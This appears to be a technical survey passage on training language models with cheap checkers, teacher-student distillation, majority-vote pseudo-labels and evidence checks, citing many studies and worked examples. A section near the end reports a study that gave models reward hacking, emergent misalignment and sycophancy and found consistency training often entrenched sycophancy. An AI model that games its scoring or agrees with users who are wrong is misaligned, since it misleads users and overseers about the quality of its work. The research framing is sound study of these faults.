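None of the real training loops in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* improved its student, so they could not show whether delivered error levels off as the student gets better. Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation, in which a simple classifier sorted points into ten classes. The checker accepted every answer within a fixed blind region. Elsewhere it compared the student's answer with that of a strong classifier and rejected any mismatch. The teacher always gave the right answer. They ran eight rounds of training 20 times and also tried two remedies:

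| Version | Initial blind-spot rate | Final delivered error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.76 | 33% |
| Corrective loop | 0.76 | 25% |
| Corrective loop with random audits of 40% of cases | 0.76 | 22% |
| Corrective loop with four checkers | 0.40 | 14% |
| Corrective loop with a perfect checker | 0 | 0% |

The student started with an error rate of 43.8%, so the conjectured floor was 33.4%. The corrective loop ended below that floor, at 24.9%, because learning from detected errors also fixed many undetected ones. The fitted value of $\gamma$ was about 0.83. A version that also trained on the accepted answers ended higher, at 29.6%. The checker's estimate of the corrective loop's delivered error was only 4.6%.

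The simulation's design almost guarantees an error floor, because the checker can never reject an answer in its blind region. The floor is therefore less informative than the small effect of the missing corrections on the student, whose final error rate was 30.4% with the flawed checker and 28.3% with a perfect one. Delivered error differed by 25 percentage points, mainly because the perfect checker stopped the student's remaining errors from reaching users. In this simulation, a better checker helped far more by filtering answers than by improving the training data.

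The more effective remedy was to use four checkers and reject an answer if any of them objected, but this required four checks per answer. The simulation also gave each checker an independent blind region. Real models' errors overlap much more. Kohli found that nine judges amounted to about two independent votes, so adding real checkers would probably help less.

The audits gave true labels to a random 40% of cases and added the errors they found to the training data. This reduced delivered error by only about 3 points, partly because many of the labels went to cases the checker could already judge. Audits worked poorly here as a source of corrections, but measuring the error rate takes far fewer labels.

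These percentages depend on the simulation's design and do not predict what a language model would do. The simulated blind region stays fixed, whereas a real checker's blind spot depends on how the student writes its answers, which changes during training. The floor is a plausible prediction, but nobody has confirmed it in a real training loop.

### When the student copies the teacher

A trigger that compares separate answers can also stop firing because the student has learned to give the teacher's answers, right or wrong. In the 10,000-question example with an error correlation of 0.5, the models disagree on 1,400 questions. The student is wrong on 1,200 of these and the teacher on 200. If the student learns the teacher's answer to all 1,400, it corrects 1,200 errors and picks up 200 new ones. It then agrees with the teacher on every question and shares all 1,000 of the teacher's errors.

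The student in this example improves from 80% accuracy to 90%, but a student that was already as accurate as the teacher would not improve. If both models start out wrong on 1,000 questions, again with a correlation of 0.5, they share 550 errors and disagree on 900 questions. After the student copies the teacher, disagreement falls from 9% to zero and shared errors rise from 550 to 1,000, but neither model is more accurate than before.

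*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* gives a similar result for numerical predictions. If $y$ is the true value, $T$ the teacher's prediction and $S$ the student's, then:

$$\mathbb{E}(y-S)^2 = \mathbb{E}(T-S)^2 + \mathbb{E}(y-T)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-T)(T-S)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the student's true error. Distillation reduces $\mathbb{E}(T-S)^2$, the gap between student and teacher. When that gap is zero, the last term is also zero, and the student's error equals the teacher's error, $\mathbb{E}(y-T)^2$.

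A student can copy more of its teacher's errors and still make fewer errors overall. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares students trained with and without a teacher on a particle physics task, sorting the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairs of models, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student did without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added, which made the student more useful on its own, but the shared mistakes made it less useful for catching the teacher's errors.

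In language models, disagreement can shrink while accuracy falls. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) measures the gap between teacher and student during on-policy distillation. In three runs of one configuration, accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 changed by −20, −6.7 and 0 percentage points, even though the gap shrinks throughout training in such runs. A change of 6.7 points is only two problems. The student improved in other pairs, including one where a small Qwen2.5 student's accuracy on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K rose from 43.6% to 48.2%.

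Disagreements can still be valuable training material. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the points in a maths solution where the student's and teacher's top choices for the next token differed. They replaced an untrained student's token with the teacher's at about 90% of these points as the student wrote. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%.

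Training captured only part of this benefit. After distillation, the student had adopted the teacher's preference at about 36% of the original points of disagreement, and new disagreements had appeared elsewhere. Across several pairs of models, accuracy did not consistently rise as more disagreements disappeared, so a builder has to test accuracy directly, even when the disagreements contain good corrections.

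### Keeping the models different

Researchers noticed this convergence well before they began distilling language models. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) describes two classifiers that label data for each other. In some experiments, their disagreement rose at first, as each learned more from its own part of the data, and then fell as they became more alike. Their error rates levelled off once their disagreement did.

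*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) proposes training two networks only on the examples where they disagree, to keep them different. The networks learn from a data set's own labels, some of which are wrong, and each network helps choose which examples the other trains on. Neither has to adopt the other's answer, so training on a disagreement need not make them more alike. Models are more likely to converge when one trains on the other's answers, as in the copying problem.

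*DualFete* (Yi, Huang and colleagues) tested two teacher models that outlined organs in medical scans. When each teacher trained on the other's outlines, the teachers agreed more, but the outlines they produced for the student got worse. The researchers then used labelled scans to measure whether each batch of outlines had improved the student, and adjusted the teachers accordingly.

In an experiment on heart scans, 10% of the training set was labelled. When the teachers learned only from the labelled scans, their student scored 86.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true outline. The score rose to 88.4 when the teachers also learned from each other, and to 90.8 when the feedback was added. Mutual training helped overall in this experiment, and a small set of labels made it work better.

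### Agreement on individual tokens

On-policy distillation applies the disagreement trigger to every token, so it works best if the teacher disagrees more with wrong solutions than with right ones. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether this holds by using the average disagreement per token to predict whether each solution was right. The student was a small Qwen3 model that had already been distilled, and the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model.

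The size of the correction did not predict whether a maths solution needed correcting. The AUROC was 0.50 and 0.49 on two sets of maths problems, no better than chance, and 0.60 on programming tasks. The largest disagreements often fell on ordinary words instead of the step where the reasoning went wrong.

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) found much the same with a Qwen3-8B student that had not yet trained with its Qwen3-32B teacher. The two models agreed on 94% of the tokens in correct solutions and 92% of those in wrong ones, where agreement means giving a token similar probabilities.

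Agreed tokens in wrong solutions made up 68% of all the tokens in the study. This mostly reflects how often the student failed. It got only 36% of the problems right, and its wrong solutions were 1.6 times as long as its right ones. The rate of agreement is more informative, and it was almost the same in right solutions (94%) as in wrong ones (92%).

Even on problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, it agreed with 93% of the tokens in the student's wrong solutions, so an inability to solve the problems does not explain the result. As in the ice-cube example, a capable teacher can predict the text that follows a mistake. Comparing the final answers that the two models reach separately would expose many of these errors, even though comparing their tokens does not.

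Ma then tried three ways of training on these solutions: using all of them, using only the right ones, and pushing the student away from the wrong ones. None consistently reduced the share of tokens in wrong solutions that both models agreed on. Even with the final answer marked right or wrong, these methods could not locate the point where a solution failed. Ma suggests finding that point by having the teacher continue from different places in the student's solution, or by labelling individual steps, but tested neither.

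*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a simpler remedy that needs no labels. It stops the student's solution once the two models have agreed closely for a sustained stretch, on the grounds that the teacher has little left to correct. This improved results on maths problems and made the training solutions much shorter. The method avoids training on text that would teach the student little, but it does not identify which solutions are wrong.

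## Training on answers the models agree on

A corrective loop does not train on answers that both models accept. Some pipelines also train on those answers, and others train only on them. If an accepted answer is wrong, training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the error. In the simulation described above, adding the accepted answers to the training data raised the delivered error.

### How the leading answer takes over

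TTRL and similar methods reward samples that match the majority answer, then sample from the updated model for the next vote. The majority answer's share of the vote therefore tends to grow, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right date for the Suez Canal, 1869, 40% of the time. It gives 1859 45% of the time and various other years in the remaining 15%. The chance that 1859 outpolls 1869 depends on the number of samples (a tie counts as half a win for each):

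| Samples | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 16 | 59% |
| 64 | 67% |
| 1,024 | 96% |

If the two percentages were swapped, the extra samples would help the right answer win instead.

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the effect of extra samples on questions with two possible answers. Let $V$ be the chance that a sampled majority differs from the answer the model gives most often. The pseudo-label is wrong with probability $V$ if the model's most common answer is right, and with probability $1-V$ if it is wrong. For $m$ samples,

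$$V \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance between the model's accuracy on the question and 50%. As $m$ grows, $V$ shrinks towards zero, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

Training then widens the gap between the answers. Suppose each round doubles the odds of the winning answer and shrinks all the others in proportion. If 1859 wins every vote, the model changes like this:

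| Rounds of training | Samples that say 1859 | Samples that say 1869 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

After one round, the chance that 1859 wins a 64-sample vote rises from 67% to 99.9%. If 1869 had won the first vote, it would have risen to 57% of samples and had about a 99% chance of winning the next vote. With steps this large, the first vote almost decides the outcome. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the outcome depends on many votes, and the answer that was more common at the start is more likely to win.

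Even weak agreement can have a large effect on training. Many of these methods use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rescales the rewards within each group of samples. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a share $f$ of the samples match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. That weight is 2 when 20% of the samples match and 0.5 when 80% do. The second case has four times as many matching samples, so the total push toward the pseudo-label is the same in both, although an answer that leads with only 20% of the samples is usually much less likely to be right.

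### Why average accuracy can rise while errors become fixed

Suppose a model answers 100 questions as closely contested as the one about the Suez Canal. On 50 of them, the right answer leads a wrong one by 45% to 40% of samples, and on the other 50 those shares are reversed, so the model's accuracy is 42.5%. If training continues until every sample gives the leading answer, and training on one question doesn't affect the others, accuracy rises to 50%, but the model now never gives the right answer to half of the questions. Before training, low agreement marked all 100 questions as uncertain. Afterwards, the samples agree completely on every question, and on 50 of them that agreement is false consensus.

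Under these assumptions, a single sample becomes as accurate as the original majority vote. A vote is usually more accurate than a single sample, so average scores usually improve even though accuracy falls on some questions.

Real training shows a similar pattern. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on three small models and tracked their performance on each maths problem. Across two of the tests, the models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse at 21.6% that they could solve at first. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, yet its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B already got most of these problems right and got worse at only 0.8% of them.

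Lin and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gains are largely an illusion of learning. They count a problem as "learned" only if the model went from failing it to solving it, but they seem to count any solvable problem as "degraded" if accuracy on it dropped. Comparing the two numbers is therefore not a fair way to weigh gains against losses. Users also benefit when a model becomes reliable on problems it used to solve only sometimes.

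The votes give clearer evidence of errors becoming entrenched. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Some decline was inevitable because Lin and colleagues chose these problems by how they turned out, but the right answer was often ahead at first. It can lose its lead through a few unlucky votes or, as the researchers suggest, because training on hard problems damages performance on easier ones.

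Someone who checks the rewards early in training could miss the problem. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of samples that got the same reward they would have got if the true answer were known. With a small Qwen3 model under TTRL, this figure fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of questions with a correct pseudo-label stayed at around 70%.

The rewards start out more accurate than the pseudo-labels because wrong answers are scattered at first. Suppose the pseudo-label is wrong and has 15% of the samples, the right answer has 10%, and other wrong answers have 75%. Those other wrong answers correctly get zero reward, so 75% of the rewards are correct even though the pseudo-label is wrong. As the samples converge on the pseudo-label, fewer rewards are correct, until at full agreement every reward for that question is wrong. Even the correct rewards do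 little to make the right answer more likely, because it also gets zero reward.

### When training on agreement helps

CANON gives the teacher copy a solution that reaches the majority answer. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports that this method improved scores in 34 of 35 combinations of model and test. The main model, a small Qwen3, gained between 1.8 and 12.1 points on the five tests, with the largest gain on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, its score rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Giving the teacher a solution known to be correct resulted in 76.9%, so labels would have added almost nothing on this test. They would have added more on GPQA, where the scores were 54.6% without labels and 62.5% with them.

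In these experiments the model trained on the test questions without their answers, but it also improved on other questions. After training on AMC, it gained 7.0 points on AIME 2024 and 5.0 on GPQA.

The gains depended on whether the original majority was right. The paper pools 1,493 cases from three models, where a case is one model's results on one question:

| Majority answer before training | Cases | Average change in accuracy |
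|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half the samples | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

The majority answer was right in 75% of cases. When at least half the samples agreed on it, it was wrong in only 4.5%. The false consensuses therefore lowered the average gain of about 6.5 points by less than 0.1 points.

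If 90% of the samples already give the wrong answer, training on that answer can lower accuracy on the question by at most 10 points. The more important loss is the remaining disagreement, which the builder might have noticed as a sign that something was wrong.

Training on agreed answers therefore works when the majority is usually right on the questions used for training. Many methods concentrate on questions where the model is unsure, so the majority's accuracy over a whole data set can be misleading. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 29,434 maths problems eight times. At least half the attempts agreed on an answer for 91% of the problems, and that answer was right 87% of the time. On the 9,218 problems where at most six attempts agreed, at least half agreed on an answer for only 72%, and it was right 69% of the time. A model trained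 on these uncertain problems would be given wrong labels more than twice as often as the overall figure suggests.

Agreement between different models can also produce useful training data. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether passages from company accounts complied with particular accounting rules. They then trained a search model to find the passages relevant to each rule. Training on 4,930 pairs of rules and passages that all three models had labelled the same way worked about as well as training on 1,616 pairs labelled by people, in that the confidence intervals overlapped.

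Labeling a passage "complied" instead of "not complied" did no harm in this task, because the search model only had to determine whether a rule applied to the passage. Requiring all three models to agree also removed many errors that only one of them made. When the models disagreed, GPT-4.1 chose "not complied" 95.5% of the time and matched the human label in only 18% of cases. But nobody checked the unanimous labels, and there were three times as many of them as human labels. The result shows that the unanimous labels were good enough to train this search model, but not that they were accurate.

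### When the same approach fails

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, a study of chart reading, had the opposite result. The study drew each data set in eight visual styles, so that the right answer to a question stayed the same while the picture changed. It then trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the model's own majority answer across the eight versions. The training set had 250 questions about bar, line and scatter charts. Another 100 questions, about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, tested how well the training carried over.

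In all five runs, the model's repeated answers agreed more often on the new chart types, but the accuracy of its majority vote on them fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. On the chart types used for training, that accuracy fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points, and agreement also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The damage was clearest where the majority had been wrong from the start, notably on scatter charts, although its size varied a lot between runs.

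The direction of the change was consistent across these runs, but they all used one model, one training set-up and artificial charts, so there is no reason to expect the same losses elsewhere. The paper mentions earlier work on natural images in which a similar method improved results on nine benchmarks.

The accuracy of the majority can't fully explain why CANON succeeded and this method failed. Before training, the chart model's majority answer was right about 70% of the time across all chart types, not far below the 75% in the CANON cases. But the chart model trained directly on its majority answers for three passes through the data, while CANON makes one pass and learns from the teacher's predictions at every token. When CANON's model was instead trained directly on the text of the majority solutions, it gained only 1.4 points on AMC instead of 10.5. A mostly correct majority is necessary,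 but a builder still has to test whether a particular method makes good use of it.

### How the training objective affects agreement

False consensus can grow even when every training example has the right answer. In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026), the teacher copy reads solutions whose final answers match the known ones, so the training uses labels. The student learns to make the same predictions without seeing the solution.

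With forward KL, an objective that pushes the student towards whatever the teacher prefers, Qwen3-8B improved from 61.4% to 84.1% on new problems from the training collection, but its average score on four other maths tests fell from 51.9% to 43.8%. Its samples also more often agreed strongly on a wrong answer. As agreement rose from just above 60% towards 100%, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43%, whereas a larger majority is normally more likely to be right.

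GEOSD, the method Jukić and Titov propose, restored the normal relationship between agreement and accuracy. Over the same range of agreement, the majority's accuracy rose from 60% to 89%. The model scored 82.7% on the training collection, almost as high as with forward KL, and 60.5% on the other tests.

GEOSD mainly changes how strongly each of the teacher's preferences affects the student, and adds a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the student. Forward KL weights a token by the teacher's probability, $q$, while GEOSD weights it by $\sqrt{pq}$, where $p$ is the student's probability. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, the weight falls from 0.9 to about 0.09. This weakens the push towards steps that make sense only to a model that has seen the solution, and the student keeps more of its alternatives.

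Both changes mattered, as did an optimiser suited to them. The new weighting scored 52.4% on the other tests without the penalty or the optimiser, and forward KL scored 50.6% with both. These results fit *ErrOPD*'s earlier finding that forward KL also passes on more of a teacher's mistakes.

CANON's developers found a more extreme failure when they let the teacher change along with the student. Within a few steps the training loss reached zero, meaning the two copies agreed perfectly, and the model's output had lost all its variety. CANON avoids this by keeping the teacher frozen. Anyone who trains a model this way needs labelled questions from outside the training set to check whether strong agreement still accompanies correct answers.

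### Repairs that use only the model's own answers

Several methods try to stop the loop from reinforcing errors without using labels or outside evidence. They differ mainly in how they handle a doubtful vote.

**Abstaining.** SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the samples and that the model produced with above-average uncertainty.

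In the Suez Canal example, where the model says 1859 45% of the time and 1869 40%, a 64-sample vote would fail this test about 71% of the time. It would reward the wrong answer, 1859, about 24% of the time, down from 67% without the test, and the right answer, 1869, only about 6% of the time. About four in five of the votes that passed would reward the wrong answer, a higher proportion than without the test, so abstaining would slow the model's shift toward 1859 but not reverse it.

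SCRL's gains vary by model and test. With 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five tests with SCRL, compared with 41.6% with TTRL. Most of that gain came from one test, Minerva, on which training with TTRL broke down. On the other four, the average rose from 48.4% to 51.2%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.6 points on average but lost 2.1 on Minerva.

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to prevent training from eliminating the right answer while the model still gives it often enough to compete with the majority answer. The method tracks the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer to a question changes between training steps. While the flip rate is high, TTRL-Guard weakens the rewards and gives a small reward to any non-majority answer with at least a quarter of the samples. Once the majority answer to a contested question has settled, the method often skips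 further training on that question.

The flip rate can be measured without labels, and the researchers found that it fell before accuracy did. With Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when the right answer wins, so it can show that a vote has settled but not whether it settled on the right answer. TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems that Llama became worse at from 60.2% to 28.0%, and it raised the three models' average scores by 2.1 to 5.1 points over TTRL.

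Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, do almost the opposite. Their method, CoDA, trains the student towards a teacher that has read a majority solution, much as CANON does. It then adds a mild penalty if a minority solution becomes more likely than it was in the original model. They also ran a diagnostic version that used the true answers to remove every question with a wrong majority. These are the average scores on five maths competitions:

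| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.0% | 29.7% |
| Majority solutions only | 53.7% | 35.3% |
| Majority solutions, wrong ones removed | 53.9% | 35.2% |
| Majority solutions with the minority penalty (CoDA) | 54.6% | 36.1% |

(The paper also gives the smaller model's score with majority solutions only as 34.4%.)

Wrong majorities seem to do harm as training continues, although removing them hardly changed these averages. On one of the competitions, HMMT 2025, accuracy rose at first in every version. It then dropped sharply with majority solutions only, declined more slowly with CoDA and stayed stable with the wrong majorities removed. The averages may not show most of this decline because they seem to reflect each version's best performance. If so, wrong majorities matter most to a builder who trains for too long, and it is hard to know when to stop without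 labels.

In a version of CoDA that picked a majority solution at random, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 10 raised the smaller model's average by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues' formula would predict such a small gain if most of the wrong votes came from the model's own preferences.

CoVerRL, a method from Pan and colleagues, trains one model as both generator and verifier. In each round, the verifier checks several solutions that reach the majority answer, and the method drops the question unless the verifier accepts more than half of them. The verifier learns from the same votes, because training rewards it for accepting majority answers and for rejecting the least common answer to each question. This can work if most majority answers are right, because the verifier may learn general signs of a bad solution and then recognise them in solutions that reach a wrong majority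 answer.

With the small Qwen3 model, the rewards stayed more than 90% accurate throughout training, and the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%. Part of that rise may come from dropping hard questions. CoVerRL beat TTRL by an average of 4.7 to 5.9 points across three models, but these scores include a second attempt whenever the verifier rejects the first. On first attempts alone, the gain was 2.7 to 3.8 points.

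The verifier was weakest on the hardest problems. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.6% of AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and judged its own answers correctly 58.8% of the time, up from 12.9% before training. A verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 85% of the time. If the 14.6% and 58.8% figures cover the same answers, the trained verifier must have accepted at least 31% of the wrong ones.

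**Voting on easier problems.** Chen and colleagues' method, STONE, takes votes on easier problems instead of hard ones. It selects problems on which the model's attempts disagree and asks the model to write up to three easier, related problems for each. For a problem about the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, the model might ask for the sum of the cosines and the sum of their squares. The model attempts each easier problem eight times, and STONE keeps up to two on which at least six attempts agree. The teacher reads the worked solutions to these, without their final answers, while it grades the student's attempt at the hard problem.

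Agreement averaged 77% on the easier problems and 54% on the hard ones, though the researchers had selected the hard ones for low agreement. When two Qwen3 models were set to reason at length before answering, STONE raised their average scores by 2.7 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.9 for a similar method that votes on the original problem.

Without that reasoning, STONE gained 13.2 and 22.7 points, more than twice the published gains for a teacher that reads the true solution. This comparison favors STONE because the published method cut off the student's attempts at 1,024 tokens, before many had reached an answer, while STONE allowed 4,096. When both methods used the same settings on a Gemma model, they performed about equally well, which is still impressive for a method that has no labels. But Chen and colleagues reported results from the best checkpoint for each test, which a builder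 without labels could not identify.

The repairs treat the Suez Canal question very differently:

| Repair | Effect when 1859 leads 1869 by 45% to 40% |
|---|---|
| SCRL (abstaining) | Usually rewards neither answer |
| TTRL-Guard (protecting the minority) | Gives 1869 a small reward while the lead keeps changing |
| CoDA (penalising the minority) | Trains towards 1859 and holds 1869 back |
| CoVerRL (training a verifier) | Trains towards 1859 unless the verifier rejects enough of its solutions |
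| STONE (voting on easier problems) | Ignores the vote and trains with solutions to related questions |

None of these methods reliably corrects a strong false consensus. If 90% of samples gave 1859, SCRL would reward it, and 1869 would have too few samples for TTRL-Guard to protect. STONE would leave the question out of training, which avoids reinforcing the error but doesn't fix it. CoVerRL might drop the question, but only if its verifier had learned to detect a mistake the same model makes nine times out of ten. A check that runs code has an advantage because its result does not depend on the model's judgement.

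The CANON researchers compared some of these repairs under the same conditions, training their main model on the 83 AMC problems with several methods. TTRL scored 70.3%, TTRL-Guard 70.5%, SCRL 71.0% and CANON 76.5%. On this test, changing how the method used the majority solutions helped much more than filtering the votes, possibly because the majority was already right on 83% of the problems, which left few bad votes to filter out. The repairs can help more when a weaker model is trained on harder questions, as with Llama in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

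### Faults other than wrong answers

Training on agreement can also strengthen or weaken a model's general habits. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults:

- Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.
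- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond its training examples, such as when a model trained to give risky financial advice also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong.
- A spurious correlation is a misleading shortcut, such as linking any mention of a restaurant's ambience with a good review.

This produced 108 faulty models. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which trains a model to give similar outputs when the wording, format or sampling changes. In one method, the model answered each question in three formats and was trained only on the answers that matched. In another, the model revised its own draft and was trained on the revision.

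Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually became less common. The best methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Spurious correlations hardly changed overall. Sycophancy usually grew, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These percentages count the runs in which a fault became less common, so they do not show how large the changes were.

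Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. A model that games its tests may do so in one sample and not in the next, so training on its typical output tends to remove the behavior. Sycophancy is more stable. If a user asks whether the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, a sycophantic model will tend to say yes across samples and answer formats, so training for consistency reinforces the wrong answer.

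The researchers also separated the effect of selecting outputs from the effect of training on the model's own text. Training on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the fall in the less stable faults, while selecting and refining outputs contributed to the growth in sycophancy. For methods that keep the highest-scoring of several outputs, they proved that selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. A builder can test for this before training by labelling some outputs for the fault and comparing their scores.

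The faults in this study were artificial, and training might affect natural faults differently. The sycophancy test still resembles the problem of shared errors, because a model that accepts a user's wrong answer may also accept another model's. If consistency training strengthens that habit in a checker, the checker will object less often, and the pipeline will record more agreement.

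## Checking agreed answers against retrieved evidence

An evidence check compares an agreed answer with retrieved documents and flags the answer if they contradict it. Unlike the repairs above, it brings in information from outside the models. Some systems already search for documents when answers differ, but the shared errors remain among the answers that match, so the proposal here is to search when answers match.

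### Why documents can expose errors that another vote misses

Tan and colleagues found that another model can catch errors it does not share. But an extra vote adds little when the models' errors are correlated. With an error correlation of 0.5, Kohli's formula gives 1.33 effective votes for two models and only 1.5 for three.

Every available model may also share some errors, which Liu calls the shared-error floor. In one of Liu's cases, all four models identified the right chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. A fifth model that left out those details would have agreed with them.

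A document can help catch a shared error because its content does not come from the models' answers. If two models both answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, their agreement reflects only what they learned in training. If an encyclopedia article gives the date as November 1869, the reader (the model that judges whether the documents support the answer) only has to detect that the dates differ. It can do this even if it would have answered 1859 without the article.

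In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on maths questions that another model had written from documents. Its answers matched the reference answers 70.1% of the time when it was given the source document and 35.8% of the time when it wasn't. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the document. The model was given the right document for each question, whereas an evidence check has to find one.

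### The procedure and its choices

An evidence check has five steps:

1. Select answers on which the teacher and student agree.
2. Break each answer into claims that a document could support or contradict.
3. Search for documents about each claim.
4. Have the reader judge each claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence".
5. Flag the answers that contain a contradicted claim, then drop them, relabel them, penalise them in training, or send them to a person or a stronger system.

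The check suits questions that published text can answer, such as questions about dates, drug doses and legal rules. For a maths problem, running code is usually a better test than a search. A builder who cannot check every agreed answer could start with those that are about to become training data, since the student may repeat any errors in them.

Long answers need to be split into separate claims because they can be partly right. Suppose both models write that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. If the pipeline checks the two claims separately, it can remove the wrong date and keep the rest. Two long answers also rarely match in full, so the pipeline has to look for individual claims that appear in both.

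Splitting an answer into claims takes more computation, however. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared each whole answer with the documents in a single pass, which made the check two to four times as fast as a claim-by-claim method. A single pass is enough if the pipeline only needs to accept or reject the answer.

The wording of the search query affects which documents the reader sees. A search for "Suez Canal 1859" will probably return pages about the start of digging, which a careless reader could mistake for support. A search for "When did the Suez Canal open?" does not favour the wrong date. A pipeline can also search for evidence against the agreed answer, as ProbeGuard does for medical questions (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026, *Unanimously Wrong*). Its instructions include the agreed answer and ask for queries that could challenge it, for example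 by finding exceptions, updated guidelines or support for another option.

Searching for counter-evidence may turn up an exception that a neutral search would miss, but it also gives the reader more material that could make a right answer look wrong. The ProbeGuard experiments did not compare the two kinds of search. Until someone does, it seems sensible to run both and give the reader all the results. Searching for the agreed answer alone should be avoided, because that query is the most likely to return pages that repeat the error.

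The pipeline should also remove near-duplicate documents before passing the rest to the reader. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer more often when given rewordings of a single document (76.5% of cases) than when given distinct pieces of evidence (67.6%).

A reader can search more than once. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained readers to search up to three times, give one of the three verdicts and list the evidence for it. During training, a correct "supported" or "contradicted" verdict earned no credit unless the reader had cited more than half of the relevant evidence. This rule discourages lucky guesses, and the evidence list lets a person check a flag quickly. The larger models in the study tended to avoid the verdict "not enough information", so a builder should test how readily a reader uses it. The reader does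 not need to know that two models agreed, and withholding this removes one reason to accept the claim.

Systems differ in how they treat a lack of evidence. Chen and colleagues' method accepts an answer unless a document contradicts it. This keeps true statements about obscure subjects, but it also keeps invented details that no document mentions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each claim with ten Wikipedia documents and leaves claims without enough evidence out of the training material.

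In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) were stricter and treated unverified claims like contradicted ones. Leaving uncertain cases out of training data often does little harm, because unlabelled questions are usually plentiful. A system that answers users would lose too many good answers this way, so it could instead give unverified answers with a note that it found no evidence.

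To relabel a flagged answer, the pipeline needs the correct answer as well as evidence that the original is wrong. Xie and colleagues had the model correct a false claim only if it seemed to have some information about the subject. They asked it whether the claim was factual, and if it replied "unknown", they removed the claim. They reasoned that training a model on unfamiliar facts can encourage it to make things up. After Llama 3 8B was trained on the revised answers, the share of true claims in its answers rose from 51.0% to 65.4% on a standard test of factual writing.

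### An example with 8,600 agreed answers

The teacher and student with an error correlation of 0.5 agreed on 8,600 of the 10,000 yes/no questions, and 800 of those answers were wrong. Suppose a search finds useful evidence for 70% of the agreed answers, right or wrong. When there is evidence, the reader flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
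|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 800 | 7,800 | 8,600 |
| With evidence | 560 | 5,460 | 6,020 |
| Flagged | 448 | 273 | 721 |
| Not flagged | 352 | 7,527 | 7,879 |

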